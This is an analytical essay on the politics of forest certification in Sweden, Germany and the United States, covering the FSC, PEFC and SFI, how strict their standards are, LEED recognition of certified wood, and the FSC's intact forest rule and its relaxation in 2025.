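At the start of the 1990s, the alliances over forestry in Sweden were much like those in Canada. The forest industry, the National Board of Forestry and the private forest owners were allied against a weaker group of environmentalists. By 1998 the large companies had left that alliance and formed a new one with the environmentalists. Most small owners, who didn't support certification, were on their own.

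Elliott and Schlaepfer give several reasons. Companies and private owners held most of Sweden's forest, so a company could change how it logged without waiting for the state, but in Canada a provincial licence requires a company to harvest a set amount of timber within a set time. Swedish companies and environmental groups were also on better terms and were used to learning from each other.

The last reason was Sweden's entry into the European Union. The industry and the forest owners had been negotiating fixed timber prices, and they now had to stop because the practice was anti-competitive. This weakened their alliance, which the negotiations had helped hold together.

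Environmental groups drove the early work on the Swedish standard, which set performance requirements. Two large companies, AssiDomän and Stora, led the industry's side. Nearly half of the FSC's certified area was in Sweden when the worldwide total was about 19 million hectares.

The structure of the sector explains much of the split. Small owners sold their logs to Swedish mills and were unknown to British shoppers. Elliott and Schlaepfer point out that campaigners can't target small producers one at a time without the media and consumers losing interest.

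Certification also costs small owners more per hectare. Suppose an audit costs $5,000. A company with 50,000 hectares pays 10 cents a hectare, while a family with 50 hectares pays $100. If 200 such families share one audit that costs $20,000, each pays $2 a hectare, still twenty times what the company pays. The FSC began allowing this kind of sharing in 1998, when it introduced a policy on group certification, according to The Forests Dialogue's *Facts and figures on European certification*.

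### German landowners and the founding of PEFC

German forest owners rejected the FSC for their own land, even though German buyers had helped push British Columbia's companies towards it. According to the World Rainforest Movement's *Certification debate in Europe*, which covers a seminar in Würzburg, the owners thought the FSC was unsuited to small-scale forestry and too heavily controlled by campaign groups.

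Cashore and his co-authors' findings on Finland may also apply to Germany. A magazine publisher in Hamburg who worried about clearcuts in Canada wanted a way to influence forestry abroad, but an owner in Bavaria could fairly ask why the same program should inspect his twenty hectares. German resistance was never complete, though, since the FSC had a German standard by 2000.

The owners responded by founding their own program, the Pan European Forest Certification scheme (PEFC), in Paris on 30 June 1999. PEFC lists twelve founding organisations, which represented owners in Germany, Sweden, Finland, France and eight other countries. European governments had already supplied some of the material for the program when ministers meeting in Lisbon in 1998 endorsed voluntary guidelines for sustainable forest management. Ben Gunneberg, PEFC's secretary general, explains in *Current Status and Experience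 of Co-operation and Efforts towards Mutual Recognition* that the guidelines were meant for use in the field.

Unlike the FSC, PEFC endorses national certification systems that meet its requirements. National bodies develop and run these systems with the backing of their country's forest owners. In 2000 PEFC endorsed the systems of Finland, Sweden, Norway, Germany and Austria. It added rules for tracking certified wood in 2002. In 2004 it endorsed systems in Australia and Chile, and changed its name to the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification because "Pan European" no longer fitted.

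Environmental groups, unions and parts of the forest industry had strong reservations about the new scheme. They said it wasn't clear that the scheme would improve forest management.

PEFC (2019) says it was founded because earlier certification suited owners of huge areas and was too expensive for millions of families and communities. The arithmetic above supports this, and the FSC evidently agreed, because it later added special procedures for small and lightly managed forests. But group certification existed a year before PEFC did, so if cost had been the only problem, the owners could have tried that first or bargained for something cheaper. They also objected that campaigners were in charge, which a lower price would not have changed.

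Meidinger (2002), in *The New Environmental Law*, saw certification programs worldwide forming two alliances, one around the FSC and one around PEFC. He treated PEFC as a partial exception to the rule that these programs keep their distance from the state, and suggested that it could be seen partly as an attempt by government agencies to regain a leading role. PEFC could cite guidelines that ministers had endorsed, while the FSC depended on the reputation of its environmental supporters.

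### Did the companies change their minds?

Cashore argues that profit alone can't explain these outcomes, because moral judgements and things people take for granted also affect which program gains authority. Regional differences give this view some support. Companies in British Columbia preferred a different program from companies across the border in the United States, and large and small forest owners within Sweden also differed.

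A sceptic would reply that the owners' costs and customers also differed. British Columbia's exporters, unlike Swedish family owners, faced organised campaigns abroad. On this reading, every owner weighed costs and benefits in the same way but faced different ones.

Testimony at the 1999 hearing supports the sceptic's view. Higginbotham said the reason for considering the FSC was the program's credibility with customers and others. Perkins added that big retailers didn't really understand the forestry issue either, and that Home Depot wanted "the problem to go away" and no pickets at its gate.

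The Forest Practices Code cost the industry a billion dollars a year and reduced the permitted harvest, but Higginbotham said companies were complying "because it is the right thing to do". He used this moral language for a law that companies had to obey, but spoke about the FSC, which they were free to refuse, only in commercial terms.

Executives asking politicians for help with export markets will naturally talk about markets, so this is limited evidence. Higginbotham also credited environmental groups with some of the recent improvement in forest practices, which suggests that he had learned something from them. But he said the FSC's governance was what his industry had disliked most, and he didn't say that anyone's opinion of it had improved.

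Companies' later behavior supports the same conclusion. A policy brief from the Scholars Strategy Network argues that firms under strict government regulation tend to abandon a private standard when environmental groups make it stricter, citing leading companies in British Columbia as an example. A company that accepted the FSC's authority could be expected to stay and contest the stricter rule from within.

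J.D. Irving, a family-owned company on Canada's east coast, is a harder case for the sceptic. It was in contact with Home Depot from 1993, six years before the retailer committed to the FSC, and some accounts say it sought certification before there was much market pressure. Lawson and Cashore think it wanted to answer its critics and stand out from its competitors. The FSC's certifiers approved some of its land in New Brunswick in 1998 and some in Maine in 2000. Irving then withdrew from the FSC in the Canadian Maritimes but stayed with it in the American Northeast.

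The Maritimes and the American Northeast have similar forests and have suffered from the same insect pest, so Lawson and Cashore look to politics to explain the difference. In the Maritimes, opponents of pesticide spraying believed that government and industry had shut them out for decades. They used the FSC's standard-setting talks to gain influence they had never had, and Irving came to feel excluded too. The talks in the American Northeast were informal and friendly.

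Irving may have left because it thought the process unfair, because it disliked the likely rules, or both. It seems to have cared about fair procedure, but the two sets of talks also produced very different standards, and Irving wasn't willing to give up clearcutting or pesticides.

The evidence for a real change of conviction is strongest in Sweden, where Elliott and Schlaepfer describe a lasting shift of alliances and a good deal of learning between old opponents. They found little such learning in Canada, but Canadian companies still moved towards the FSC within about two years of Greenpeace's change of tactics. Market pressure was evidently enough to move them without much change in belief, so the Swedish companies' decision to join doesn't by itself show that their beliefs had changed.

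Meidinger objects to calling certification "market-driven" because environmental groups set out to harness market forces rather than respond to them. B&Q put pressure on MacMillan Bloedel because campaigners and shoppers thought some kinds of logging were wrong. Moral conviction therefore helps explain why the exporters changed course, but most of the evidence of such conviction is about people outside those companies.

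The large Swedish companies had an alternative to the FSC from 2000, when PEFC endorsed a Swedish system. Staying with the FSC after that is better evidence of conviction than joining it in the 1990s, though a company that supplied B&Q may not have been free to leave, because B&Q had asked for the FSC by name.

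## The United States: two rival forest labels

The American Forest & Paper Association (AF&PA), the national trade group for forest and paper companies, responded to the FSC by launching its own label, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), a year after the FSC's founding assembly. *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative of the American Forest & Paper Association* dates the launch to 14 October 1994 and describes a set of forest principles with 12 guidelines for applying them. *Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) describes SFI as a more industry-friendly alternative to the FSC.

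SFI began as a code of conduct that the industry wrote for itself, and no outsider verified compliance. Over the next 13 years it acquired nearly all the structures and procedures of the competing program.

### From a code of conduct to an independent board

All AF&PA members committed to applying the code on their own land. This land made up only 14% of American timberland but produced 36% of the wood harvested in 1995. According to *The Sustainable Forestry Initiative Program*, Sampson's sympathetic history, companies reported their own progress to the association. A panel of 18 people from conservation groups, universities, professional bodies and government then checked that the association had analysed and presented the figures honestly.

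The panel later began to worry about whether the companies' reports were true. In 1999 it helped set up a monitoring project with two foresters, one from the US Forest Service and one working with a conservation group. They made more than 50 field reviews in three years.

Outside audits had become an option in 1998. The association had resisted them, arguing that a company's commitment to meet the standard should be enough. In *Environmental Certification Programs and U.S. Environmental Law*, Meidinger (2001) thought industry programs were backing away from this position because few people trust a company that certifies itself. Auditors certified about 283,000 hectares in the first year. Sampson expected the total to pass 34 million hectares by the end of 2002, more than the FSC had then certified worldwide.

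The association's market research showed that running the program in-house also limited its credibility. In 2001 the association handed control of the standard to a 15-member board, with five seats each for conservation groups, for academics and other professionals, and for the industry. The board became legally separate in January 2002. Its successor, SFI Inc., dates from 2007 and also took over labelling and promotion. TTJ, a timber trade magazine, presented this takeover as the final step to independence.

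*Assessment of the Revised Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) Program* (2016), which the consultancy Indufor prepared for PEFC, describes SFI's board as 18 people in three chambers: economic, environmental and social. The FSC had divided its members into the same three chambers in 1996.

Bernstein and Cashore read changes of this kind as convergence on a shared idea of proper governance. AF&PA gave up control step by step, and each step brought SFI closer to the FSC's model. If the association had only wanted a cheaper label, it could have kept control of the rules and spent the money on advertising. By 2007 both sides at least acted as if a forest label needed outside auditors and a board that the industry didn't run.

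Other observers saw the resemblance. The Congressional Research Service's *Forest Certification Programs* calls the two programs "very similar in many regards" and says that both negotiate among environmental, social and economic interests. An article in BuildingGreen's newsletter suggested that the rival programs were becoming so similar to the FSC that the choice might not matter. A group of environmental organisations wrote in to disagree, accepting that SFI was improving but saying that its rules for keeping a forest natural were still much weaker than the FSC's.

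Sampson's account fits poorly with the convergence reading, though, because market research prompted the association to change, and a program can adopt what its customers expect even if the people who run it haven't changed their views. Equal chambers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because a seat for environmental interests can go to a fierce critic of logging or to a group on good terms with timber companies, and industry programs had been recruiting groups of the second kind.

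### Measuring how strict a standard is

Scholars were having an argument about rules similar to the one in BuildingGreen. Some expected rival programs to race to the bottom, each loosening its rules to attract companies. Others thought competition for buyers' trust would raise both standards. A third possibility was that weaker programs would move toward the FSC's standards, and a fourth was that the programs' standards would diverge as each served its own supporters. Researchers claimed to have found several of these patterns in the same industry.

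Judge-Lord and colleagues thought bias explained some of the disagreement, but that much of it came from using the word "stringency" for different things. One of them was the Cashore of the three-phase account, so this was partly a check on expectations he had helped to create. They separated three measures:

- Scope is the number of issues on which a standard has any requirement.
- Prescriptiveness is how far the standard imposes fixed requirements and leaves the company no discretion.
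- Performance level is how much a requirement demands, such as the width of a strip of trees.

The coding for prescriptiveness recorded whether the company must follow each rule and whether the rule specifies a result or only a procedure. Some invented rules about streams show how this works.

| Invented rule | Prescriptiveness |
|---|---|
| Companies should consider protecting streams | Flexible |
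| Companies should aim to leave 50 feet of trees beside a stream | Flexible, because the number is only advice |
| Companies must write a plan for protecting streams | Somewhat prescriptive |
| Companies must leave 50 feet of trees beside a stream | Most prescriptive |
| Companies must leave 100 feet of trees beside a stream | Most prescriptive, with a higher performance level |

All five rules count the same for scope because each covers streams. Someone who compared only tables of contents would conclude that the five standards were equally strict. Prescriptiveness distinguishes the first rule from the fourth but not the fourth from the fifth, which is why the third measure, performance level, is needed. Few real rules include a number, so for most issues the researchers could only compare performance levels in words and couldn't add them up into a score.

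The rules for old growth, forest that has never been logged or has stood for a very long time, illustrate the difference between the two programs. Under the FSC's American standard, a company normally has to map old growth as conservation forest and leave the oldest surviving trees standing. It must also restore some old growth where it would naturally occur. SFI required companies to support and take part in programs for conserving old growth, but did not require them to identify or restore any themselves.

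Both standards cover old growth, so they tie on scope. The FSC's ban on cutting the oldest trees is mandatory and specifies a result, which puts it in the top category for prescriptiveness. SFI's rule calls for participation but lets the company decide what to support, so it ranks lower. On performance level, the FSC standard protects particular trees, while SFI's sets no amount. This difference would matter a great deal to a company with a valuable stand of 300-year-old trees, but checking only whether both standards mention old growth would not reveal it.

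### What changed between 2008 and 2016

The study followed the two American standards from 2008 to 2016 on 48 issues drawn from a report for the US Green Building Council. Together, the two programs covered about a third of the country's commercially harvested timberland, including most of the corporate-owned timberland.

The scope of the standards, meaning the range of topics they covered, barely changed, although both programs added carbon emissions in 2010. Their prescriptiveness changed a lot, and nearly all of that change came in 2010, when both programs made big revisions.

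| Change in prescriptiveness, 2010 | Issues | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Only the FSC tightened | 16 | Clearcutting, protected areas, old growth |
| Only SFI tightened | 4 | Worker training, the look of logged land |
| Both tightened, the FSC by more | 1 | Streams |
| Both tightened by a similar amount | 3 | Carbon, management plans, public consultation |
| The FSC moved towards SFI | 3 | Continual improvement, community benefits, land tenure |
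| Neither changed | 21 | |

At least one program changed its rules on 27 issues, and on 21 of these, shown in the first three rows, the programs moved apart. Usually the program that was already stricter became more so. Only the FSC added requirements on 16 issues, and its rules were already more prescriptive on all of them. On old growth, the gap widened because SFI loosened its rule while the FSC tightened its own.

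The programs moved closer together on three issues, each time because the FSC changed its requirements. It added requirements on continual improvement, where SFI had been stricter, and dropped some on community benefits and tenure. SFI, the industry's program, did not move up towards the FSC's benchmark on any issue that year.

In 2015, SFI tightened its rules on toxic chemicals, plantations and harvesting on tribal land, all areas where its rules had been weaker than the FSC's. The changes probably cost companies money, so they are hard to dismiss as cosmetic. On plantations, SFI was following the FSC, which had tightened its rules five years earlier. But SFI's rules on the other 45 issues did not change, so the 2015 revision closed only a little of the gap that had opened between the two programs in 2010.

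There was no race to the bottom, since the two programs never both loosened their rules on the same issue. They also rarely tightened the same rule, so it was not much of a race to the top. Judge-Lord and colleagues call the pattern "upwardly divergent" because both standards became more prescriptive, but the FSC's did so faster.

The kinds of rules each program added help explain this. The FSC's additions mostly required companies to make logged forests behave more like natural ones, which means leaving valuable wood standing. SFI was stricter about things that companies might do anyway or that help the industry as a whole. An ugly clearcut beside a highway damages every timber company's reputation, but the company that made it bears only a small part of the damage. A common rule about appearances is therefore in the industry's interest, even without pressure from campaigners.

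Worker training is similar, and SFI has made progress on it. According to Sampson's history, the share of wood delivered to its members' mills by trained loggers rose from 34% in 1995 to 94%. Most of those mills buy over half their timber from private landowners whose land they don't control, so the training reaches forests that neither label covers. It can do some good on family woodlots even though SFI's standard is lax about old growth.

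Similar wording can also hide the difference between the two programs. Earlier talks between campaigners and companies had produced the idea of "high conservation value" forests, and SFI's board soon added rules on "forests of exceptional conservation value". SFI's rules were much less prescriptive, but a buyer who saw both phrases in a brochure could easily assume they meant the same thing.

### How much weight the coding can bear

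Each standard had one big revision in the period, so most of the result depends on the FSC's approval of its detailed American standard in 2010. That standard had many more requirements than the national template before it. If certifiers were already applying some of that detail under regional rules, companies would have noticed a smaller change than the coding shows.

Counting issues also gives each the same weight, so a new rule on public access changes the total as much as a new rule on clearcutting, though few forest owners would consider them equal. The researchers deliberately left out audits and enforcement, but a prescriptive rule that auditors seldom check may protect less forest than a vague one they check carefully.

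The same paper compared the two global frameworks, the FSC's principles and criteria and PEFC's requirements for national systems. Between 2008 and 2015, PEFC added prescriptive requirements slightly faster than the FSC, and the two frameworks converged, though the FSC's remained stricter, especially on ecology. Rivalry evidently doesn't always push standards apart. The American result may be partly due to the country itself, or to comparing detailed national rules instead of general principles.

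*Inside the Velvet Glove* follows Towards Sustainable Mining, a Canadian industry program, through a period when membership became less valuable to companies. The program survived by becoming less strict in some respects and stricter in others. Asking only whether a standard got tougher overall would miss a mix of changes like this. SFI's 2010 changes on old growth and training look a bit like such a trade.

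### Agreeing on the arena

By about 2007 the two American programs had similar governance, but in 2010 their rules moved further apart. This fits poorly with the three-phase account, under which the disputes of the second phase should build a community that accepts shared rule. If companies and campaigners had been learning from each other since the 1990s, one might expect them to have moved closer on clearcutting by then.

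Under Bernstein and Cashore's definition of political legitimacy, the third phase requires people to agree on the arena in which they settle the rules, but they can still disagree about the outcome. Disagreement about clearcuts is therefore not evidence against the theory.

The reply is correct but incomplete, because the United States has two arenas. The two camps seem to agree roughly on what a proper arena looks like, but they disagree on which one should decide. A company that disliked the FSC's new rules in 2010 didn't have to fight them from within the economic chamber, because SFI offered a certificate with an independent board, outside audits and easier rules on most ecological questions. Campaigners who found SFI too weak could likewise stay in the FSC and criticise SFI from there. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, still publishes comparisons that favour the FSC,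 one of which cites the 2020 study.

Having two respected programs may even make it easier for their rules to diverge. In a single program, people who wanted more protection for old growth would have had to bargain with those who wanted less. Instead, each group could revise its own standard, and in 2010 the two programs changed their old-growth rules in opposite directions.

This doesn't refute the theory, which allows a program to remain in the second phase indefinitely. It also allows for a third phase in which several programs share a set of minimum standards, so SFI and the FSC wouldn't have to merge. SFI's changes in 2015 could be the beginning of such a set, though they covered only three of 48 issues. The American case does weaken the argument for treating governance as an early sign of a settlement. SFI had an independent board in 2001, but no settlement followed for at least the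 next 15 years.

### The two labels in 2025 and 2026

SFI is now much bigger than FSC in the United States. PEFC (2025) lists 28.6 million hectares of SFI forest there in December 2025. FSC US's *2026-2028 Strategic Plan* (2025) lists about 15 million hectares (37 million acres) of FSC forest in December 2024. SFI also has 116.3 million hectares in Canada, about four times its American area.

FSC's certified area worldwide grew 7.4% to 171.4 million hectares, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). But its American branch acknowledges that its own certified acreage has "plateaued" over the past decade, and it lists competing standards with more money and simpler messages among its risks. The branch has also struggled to balance its membership chambers, which had 79 economic, 22 environmental and 17 social members at the end of 2024. SFI's certified area fell from the 370 million acres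 reported in SFI (2024) to 350 million in SFI (2025).

The certified areas in the United States overlap, so adding them together would count some forests twice. Minnesota's Department of Natural Resources, for example, holds both certificates. Bureau Veritas audits it for both, as its *SFI Forest Management Audit Report* (2025) and *FSC Forest Management Audit Public Summary Report* (2026) show. An owner with both certificates has to meet whichever program's rule is stricter on each issue, and can sell to buyers who insist on either label.

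Recognition between programs mostly follows the old alliances. SFI signed a mutual recognition agreement in 2000 with the American Tree Farm System, which certifies small private owners. PEFC endorses SFI, so wood from an SFI forest can carry PEFC's label if the seller has the right tracking certificate. SFI and the FSC appear to be far from a similar arrangement, judging by Minnesota's separate audits.

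Builders have come closer to treating the labels as interchangeable. LEED, the US Green Building Council's rating system, awards points for a building's materials, and for years its certified-wood credit recognised only the FSC. This led to a dispute that LEEDuser, a guide for builders, calls the "wood wars". On 21 January 2026 the council announced that wood certified under the FSC, SFI or PEFC would count in LEED v5, the newest version, according to SFI's *New determination marks significant advancement in promoting use of sustainably sourced wood* (2026).

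LEED v5 still ranks FSC above SFI and PEFC. FSC US's *Opportunities to Earn Points in LEED v5 Using FSC-certified Wood* (2026) lists a score of 5 for products labeled "FSC 100%" and 4 for "FSC Mix". SFI or PEFC wood scores 3 (SFI 2026). A builder multiplies each product's cost by its score, adds up the results for the category, and earns a point if the total exceeds the products' actual cost.

Suppose a project spends $100,000 on flooring and only the wood has a score. Just over $20,000 of FSC 100% wood would earn the point, compared with about $33,000 of SFI wood. But if the builder already planned to spend $45,000 on wood, the category would reach 225% with FSC 100% and 135% with SFI. In a whole-building project, where only one point is available, either would earn it. In an interior-design project, where passing 200% earns a second point, the FSC 100% wood would earn two points and the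 SFI wood one.

For structural timber, a pilot credit gives one point for 15 products that score at least 3. SFI wood scores exactly 3, so the credit gives builders no reason to pay extra for FSC beams, although the older versions of LEED remain open to new projects until June 2027.

SFI's staff are now asking the council to recognise SFI's 100% label and to give more weight to its rules on buying wood from uncertified land. So the two programs share an arena, but it belongs to a body that rates buildings. That body can decide how much each label is worth to a builder, but not how wide a forest company's stream buffers should be.

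Evidence on other large buyers is thinner. SFI says that over 50 customers, consortia, sustainability frameworks and market-access policies recognised it in the last five years, and that about 85% of its certified organisations report steady or rising demand. The first figure counts retailers together with policy documents, and the second combines steady demand with growth. Both are consistent with many buyers accepting the SFI label, but they don't show how many would refuse it, as Home Depot seemed to promise to do in 1999.

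The FSC's new American standard took effect on 1 April 2026, and certificate holders have 18 months to comply before certificates under the old version expire (FSC 2026). The FSC acknowledges that owners may need several years to meet some requirements on conservation areas and climate change, and it offers temporary substitutes for those (FSC 2026). FSC US hopes to reach 45 million certified acres by the end of 2028 without weakening the standard.

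Owners will therefore face new demands while they have the option of switching to a rival program with an acceptable label. Renewals in 2027 will give some indication of whether owners accept the FSC's authority, but a decision to stay will be hard to interpret because FSC 100% wood still earns the top LEED score and some customers may insist on it.

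## The Forest Stewardship Council's rule on intact forests

The FSC has already tried to impose a rule that was expensive for some of its members. In 2014 its General Assembly voted to protect most of the untouched forest inside certified areas, including forest that governments had licensed companies to log. If the FSC had reached political legitimacy, companies that disliked the rule would have followed it while arguing for a change, and would have lost little business to companies outside the FSC. In 2025, after warnings that companies would leave, the assembly dropped the rule's fixed limits.

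### What the members voted for

An intact forest landscape is an unbroken stretch of natural ecosystems, at least 50,000 hectares in area and 10 kilometres wide, with no signs of significant human activity. *Intact Forest Landscapes* (Davies, 2025), a discussion paper that the FSC's board requested, traces the idea to a 2001 mapping study by Greenpeace Russia and Global Forest Watch. Hunting and very old logging don't disqualify a forest, but a new logging road does. A company can destroy an intact landscape while cutting few trees, because a road through the middle may leave two pieces that are both too small to qualify.

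The FSC already required companies to maintain large natural forests, but only in general terms. In its motion, FSC's *High Conservation Value 2 (HCV2)* (2014), Greenpeace International proposed requiring the groups that write national standards to protect "the vast majorities" of intact landscapes. Where no such standard was in force by the end of 2016, companies would by default have to protect at least 80% of the intact forest in their certified area.

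One of the seconders came from AMATA, a Brazilian forestry company in the economic chamber. FSC US recalled that Greenpeace's lobbying at the assembly included custom-labelled soft drinks and leaves dropped on the members. The motion passed with over 90% support, according to Mongabay (2014).

The vote is weaker evidence of shared rule than it appears, because many members accepted the procedure without knowing what it would lead to. Timber companies were voting to limit their own logging, but Davies reports that many members from tropical countries believed careful, low-impact logging would still be allowed. Several people told Davies they were surprised or even sorry that the motion had passed, now that its implications were clearer.

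The rule could be very costly for a company with a concession, a licence to log public land. Suppose a concession covers 200,000 hectares, of which 150,000 are intact. The 80% rule puts 120,000 hectares off limits, or 60% of the concession. The government licence may still require the company to harvest the amount planned for the whole area, so following the FSC's rule could mean breaking the terms of the licence.

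In 2017 the members asked for studies of the rule's effects. The Congo Basin study estimated that 80% protection would reduce employment by 27%, while the Canadian study projected no job losses in the first ten years. The committee in charge of the studies considered the economic analyses a worst case because they left out other ways of earning money from a forest.

The FSC relaxed the rule several times before replacing it.

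| Date | What companies had to do |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Leave 80% of the intact forest in the certified area undisturbed, unless a national standard says otherwise |
| July 2018 | The same, but with limited logging allowed in up to 5% of the protected core if it brings lasting conservation and social benefits |
| June 2020 | National standards may set a lower share, normally above 50% |
| January 2023 | Existing certificate holders in Latin America and Central Africa may go down to 50% if they have nowhere else to log |
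| March 2025 | Some companies in countries testing new rules get further temporary exemptions |
| October 2025 | No fixed share; companies must maintain the forest's ecological integrity and monitor it |

Russia's national standard went lower than the 2020 guidance, to 30% under some conditions.

### Did the rule drive companies out?

*Three essays on the economics of voluntary certification* (Isman, 2024), a Toulouse doctoral thesis that library catalogues list under the name Obst, includes a chapter on this question written with three co-authors. The chapter compares about 200 concessions that were at least 30% intact forest with 3,206 that had no intact forest. The concessions were in Russia, Brazil, the Congo Basin and Canada outside British Columbia, and each had kept the same tenant since at least 2011.

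The method, difference-in-differences, compares how certification changed in the two groups. The groups can start at different levels, but the comparison is valid only if certification was following the same trend in both before the vote and nothing else affected one group more than the other afterwards.

Certification became more common in both groups until 2015. It then declined among the concessions with intact forest and kept growing among the rest. Across all the countries, the estimated effect by 2021 was a fall of about 5 percentage points. The margin of error runs from a fall of almost 13 points to a rise of almost 3, so there may have been no effect. In Russia alone, the estimate was a fall of between 3 and 22 points.

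The Russian result is consistent with companies weighing costs and benefits, but it is fragile. The two groups were already diverging between 2012 and 2013, before the vote. When Isman and co-authors added concessions with smaller shares of intact forest, the Russian effect was no longer significant, although the effect for all countries became significant in some years. They call the Russian evidence "suggestive", which seems right.

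The comparison also can't show whether a company left because of the cost or because it felt unfairly treated. Isman and colleagues found only two certificates in the audit reports that ended after an auditor reported a breach of the new rule. Nobody can follow the Russian companies any further, because no Russian forest has held an active FSC certificate since the program withdrew over the war in Ukraine.

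The same chapter has evidence on whether the rule protected the forest. Between 2000 and 2013, the 58 concessions that held certificates in 2013 lost intact forest at about 2.9% of the original area a year, compared with 1.6% for uncertified ones. After the vote, their annual losses fell relative to the uncertified group's, by about 2 percentage points in 2014–2016 and about 1.4 points in 2017–2020. Most of the improvement therefore came before the rule took effect, perhaps because companies plan their logging years ahead.

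But there is only one earlier measurement of intact-forest loss, so it is impossible to check whether the two groups were already converging. The certified concessions had also lost 38% of their intact forest by 2013, compared with 21% in the others, so they may have had less left that was easy to reach. The rule also did not reduce tree-cover loss from causes other than fire. Companies may have cut as much as before while building fewer roads into intact areas, but the study didn't test this.

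By 2020, 15 of the 58 concessions had lost more than a fifth of the intact forest mapped in 2016, yet the available audit reports recorded a major violation of the rule in only one of the 15. This is the most awkward finding for the FSC, although some of the companies may have left it by then or done the damage on land outside the certificate. In the one recorded case, the auditors relied on paperwork and reports from campaign groups, and accepted updated plans and procedures as a correction. The company didn't have to make up for the forest it had already logged.

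A company in this position keeps its certificate without following the rule, so it need not accept the FSC's authority or even pay the cost of complying.

### Choosing a lenient auditor

Companies choose their own certifier, and in another chapter Isman estimated how much they value a lenient one. Isman collected the audit results of forests in the Americas and much of Asia that held an FSC certificate for at least a year between 2015 and 2019. The data included over 6,000 yearly observations and covered about a third of all FSC certificates. A survey in 24 languages added more than 380 reports of what companies paid.

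An outsider can't see the violations that an auditor missed, so Isman compared how many violations different certifiers reported in similar forests. The comparison included a statistical correction in case badly run forests tend to pick particular certifiers. The most lenient certifier reported about a third as many violations as the strictest. The number a certifier reported roughly doubled when the FSC's accreditation body inspected it.

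Isman then modelled each year as a three-step game. Certifiers set their prices, forest companies decide whether to certify and with whom, and the certifiers then report some share of the violations, which the companies must correct at their own expense. The companies' choices imply that they would pay over $4,000 more for a certifier that reports one standard deviation fewer violations. This is about 40% of the average fee and half of the average company's net gain from certification.

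Isman could use the model to estimate what would happen if the FSC made its most lenient certifiers stricter. Invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. If 100 forests have certificates and auditors find 4 violations in each, companies correct 400 violations. If stricter auditors find 8 in each but 30 forests leave, companies correct 560. If auditors find 16 in each but 70 forests leave, the total drops to 480.

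Isman estimates that raising the minimum level of strictness by up to about 250% would improve the total across certified forests and those that drop out, while larger increases would make it worse. Isman also estimates that excluding the most lenient certifier would reduce the number of FSC participants by almost 6% but still raise the total by 2.5%. So the FSC could do more good by enforcing its rules more strictly, though it would be somewhat smaller.

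These estimates have several limits. Isman measured quality by the number of violations auditors report, not by the condition of the forest. The model also assumes that companies don't break fewer rules when they expect a tougher audit. Every forest in the data was certified at some point, so the data can't show whether a more credible label would attract new companies.

A company that prefers lenient auditors may still accept the FSC's authority, just as a driver who prefers roads without speed cameras may still obey the speed limit. The predicted departures are stronger evidence that companies reject that authority, because few companies would be expected to leave over stricter enforcement in the third phase.

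### Why the FSC gave up the fixed limits

In 2025 the FSC faced this trade-off. Its accreditation body had begun to cite certifiers for major failures because they hadn't dealt with clients who ignored the intact-forest rule in their logging plans. If the certifiers passed these findings on to their clients, many companies would probably have to give up their certificates. According to Davies, local FSC staff expected to lose 1.5 to 2.5 million of about 9.5 million certified hectares in Brazil. In the Republic of the Congo they expected to lose 3 million hectares, nearly all the FSC-certified area there. The board responded in March with the temporary exemptions.

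That October the members went further and passed FSC's *Moving Beyond Fixed Thresholds to Outcome-Based Conservation for Intact Forest Landscapes (IFLs)* (2025), known as motion 45. Joeri Zwerts, a biologist at Utrecht University and a member of the environmental chamber, proposed it, and members of the economic and social chambers seconded it. It replaces the fixed shares with practices suited to each landscape. Companies must monitor wildlife, using a before-and-after comparison or a similar study design, and change how they log if the results are bad.

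Zwerts argues that the old rule protected very little. The motion puts the FSC's share of the world's intact forest at 0.6%. Zwerts expects that if certified companies stay out of a forest the government has zoned for logging, a company with weaker standards or an illegal logger will go in. Zwerts also says, in Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*, that the FSC would soon have lost all relevance in the Amazon without the motion.

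Good evidence supports part of this argument. Zwerts and colleagues took 1.3 million camera-trap images in 14 logging concessions and found more large mammals, such as forest elephants and gorillas, in the FSC-certified concessions than in the others. But the study compared certified logging with other logging, so it doesn't show that certified logging is as good as leaving an intact forest alone. The International Union for Conservation of Nature considers industrial extraction inappropriate in such forests even when companies manage it well.

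The threat that companies would leave was credible. ATIBT, a tropical timber trade association, supported the motion along with the conservation group WWF. Its *FSC GA* (2025) says that some companies in the Congo Basin had already had to abandon certification. Companies also had an alternative in PEFC, whose certified area in Africa grew from 3.1 million hectares in September 2025 to 5.6 million in December, according to PEFC (2025) and PEFC's next count. Wood Central's *More Than 7 Per Cent of the World's Forests Are Now PEFC-Certified* reports a gain of 2.2 million hectares in the Republic of the Congo over the year.

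These figures don't show that anyone switched, because one forest can hold both certificates. But PEFC was growing fast in the country where the FSC feared losing almost everything, and the motion's rationale names PEFC as a competitor. In 2014 Greenpeace had tried to reassure critics of its proposal by pointing out that the rule would bind only companies that wanted FSC certification, but this was also the rule's main weakness.

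### Is the FSC losing legitimacy?

Greenpeace International gave up its FSC membership in 2018, four years after winning the vote on intact forests. It said it was no longer confident that the FSC could consistently guarantee enough protection, especially where governments are weak. In 2021 it published a long criticism of certification schemes, *Destruction: Certified*. Isman cites that report for both its complaint about lax enforcement and its view that the FSC has the most demanding forest standard.

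Greenpeace left the FSC even though it rated the FSC's rules above any rival's. It complained that the FSC didn't make companies follow them, which suggests that Greenpeace had expected the rules to be binding. By leaving, Greenpeace International also gave up its vote on the motions that later undid its rule.

Academic critics had expected something like this. Moog, Spicer and Böhm (2015), in *The Politics of Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives*, argued that the FSC had brought opposing groups together to agree on standards but had failed to transform commercial forestry or stop tropical deforestation. They blamed market forces and companies' greater resources, and thought frustrated campaign groups might leave, which would damage the FSC's legitimacy.

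The history of the intact-forest rule partly supports them. In 2022 the environmental and social chambers backed a plan to pay for protecting these forests, but it failed in the economic chamber. One suggested reason is that companies selling FSC products expected to have to contribute. The chambers had equal votes, but this didn't help the environmental and social chambers much because the economic chamber could refuse to pay.

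Other votes fit the argument less well. Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting* criticises the same assembly for agreeing to certify plantations on land cleared of natural forest between 1994 and 2020. But that motion won large majorities in all three chambers, and many environmental groups favoured it more strongly than the companies did. Eco-Business' *Debate over forest certification speaks of change, challenges* reports a different complaint from some members, that the search for consensus stalls or weakens important changes.

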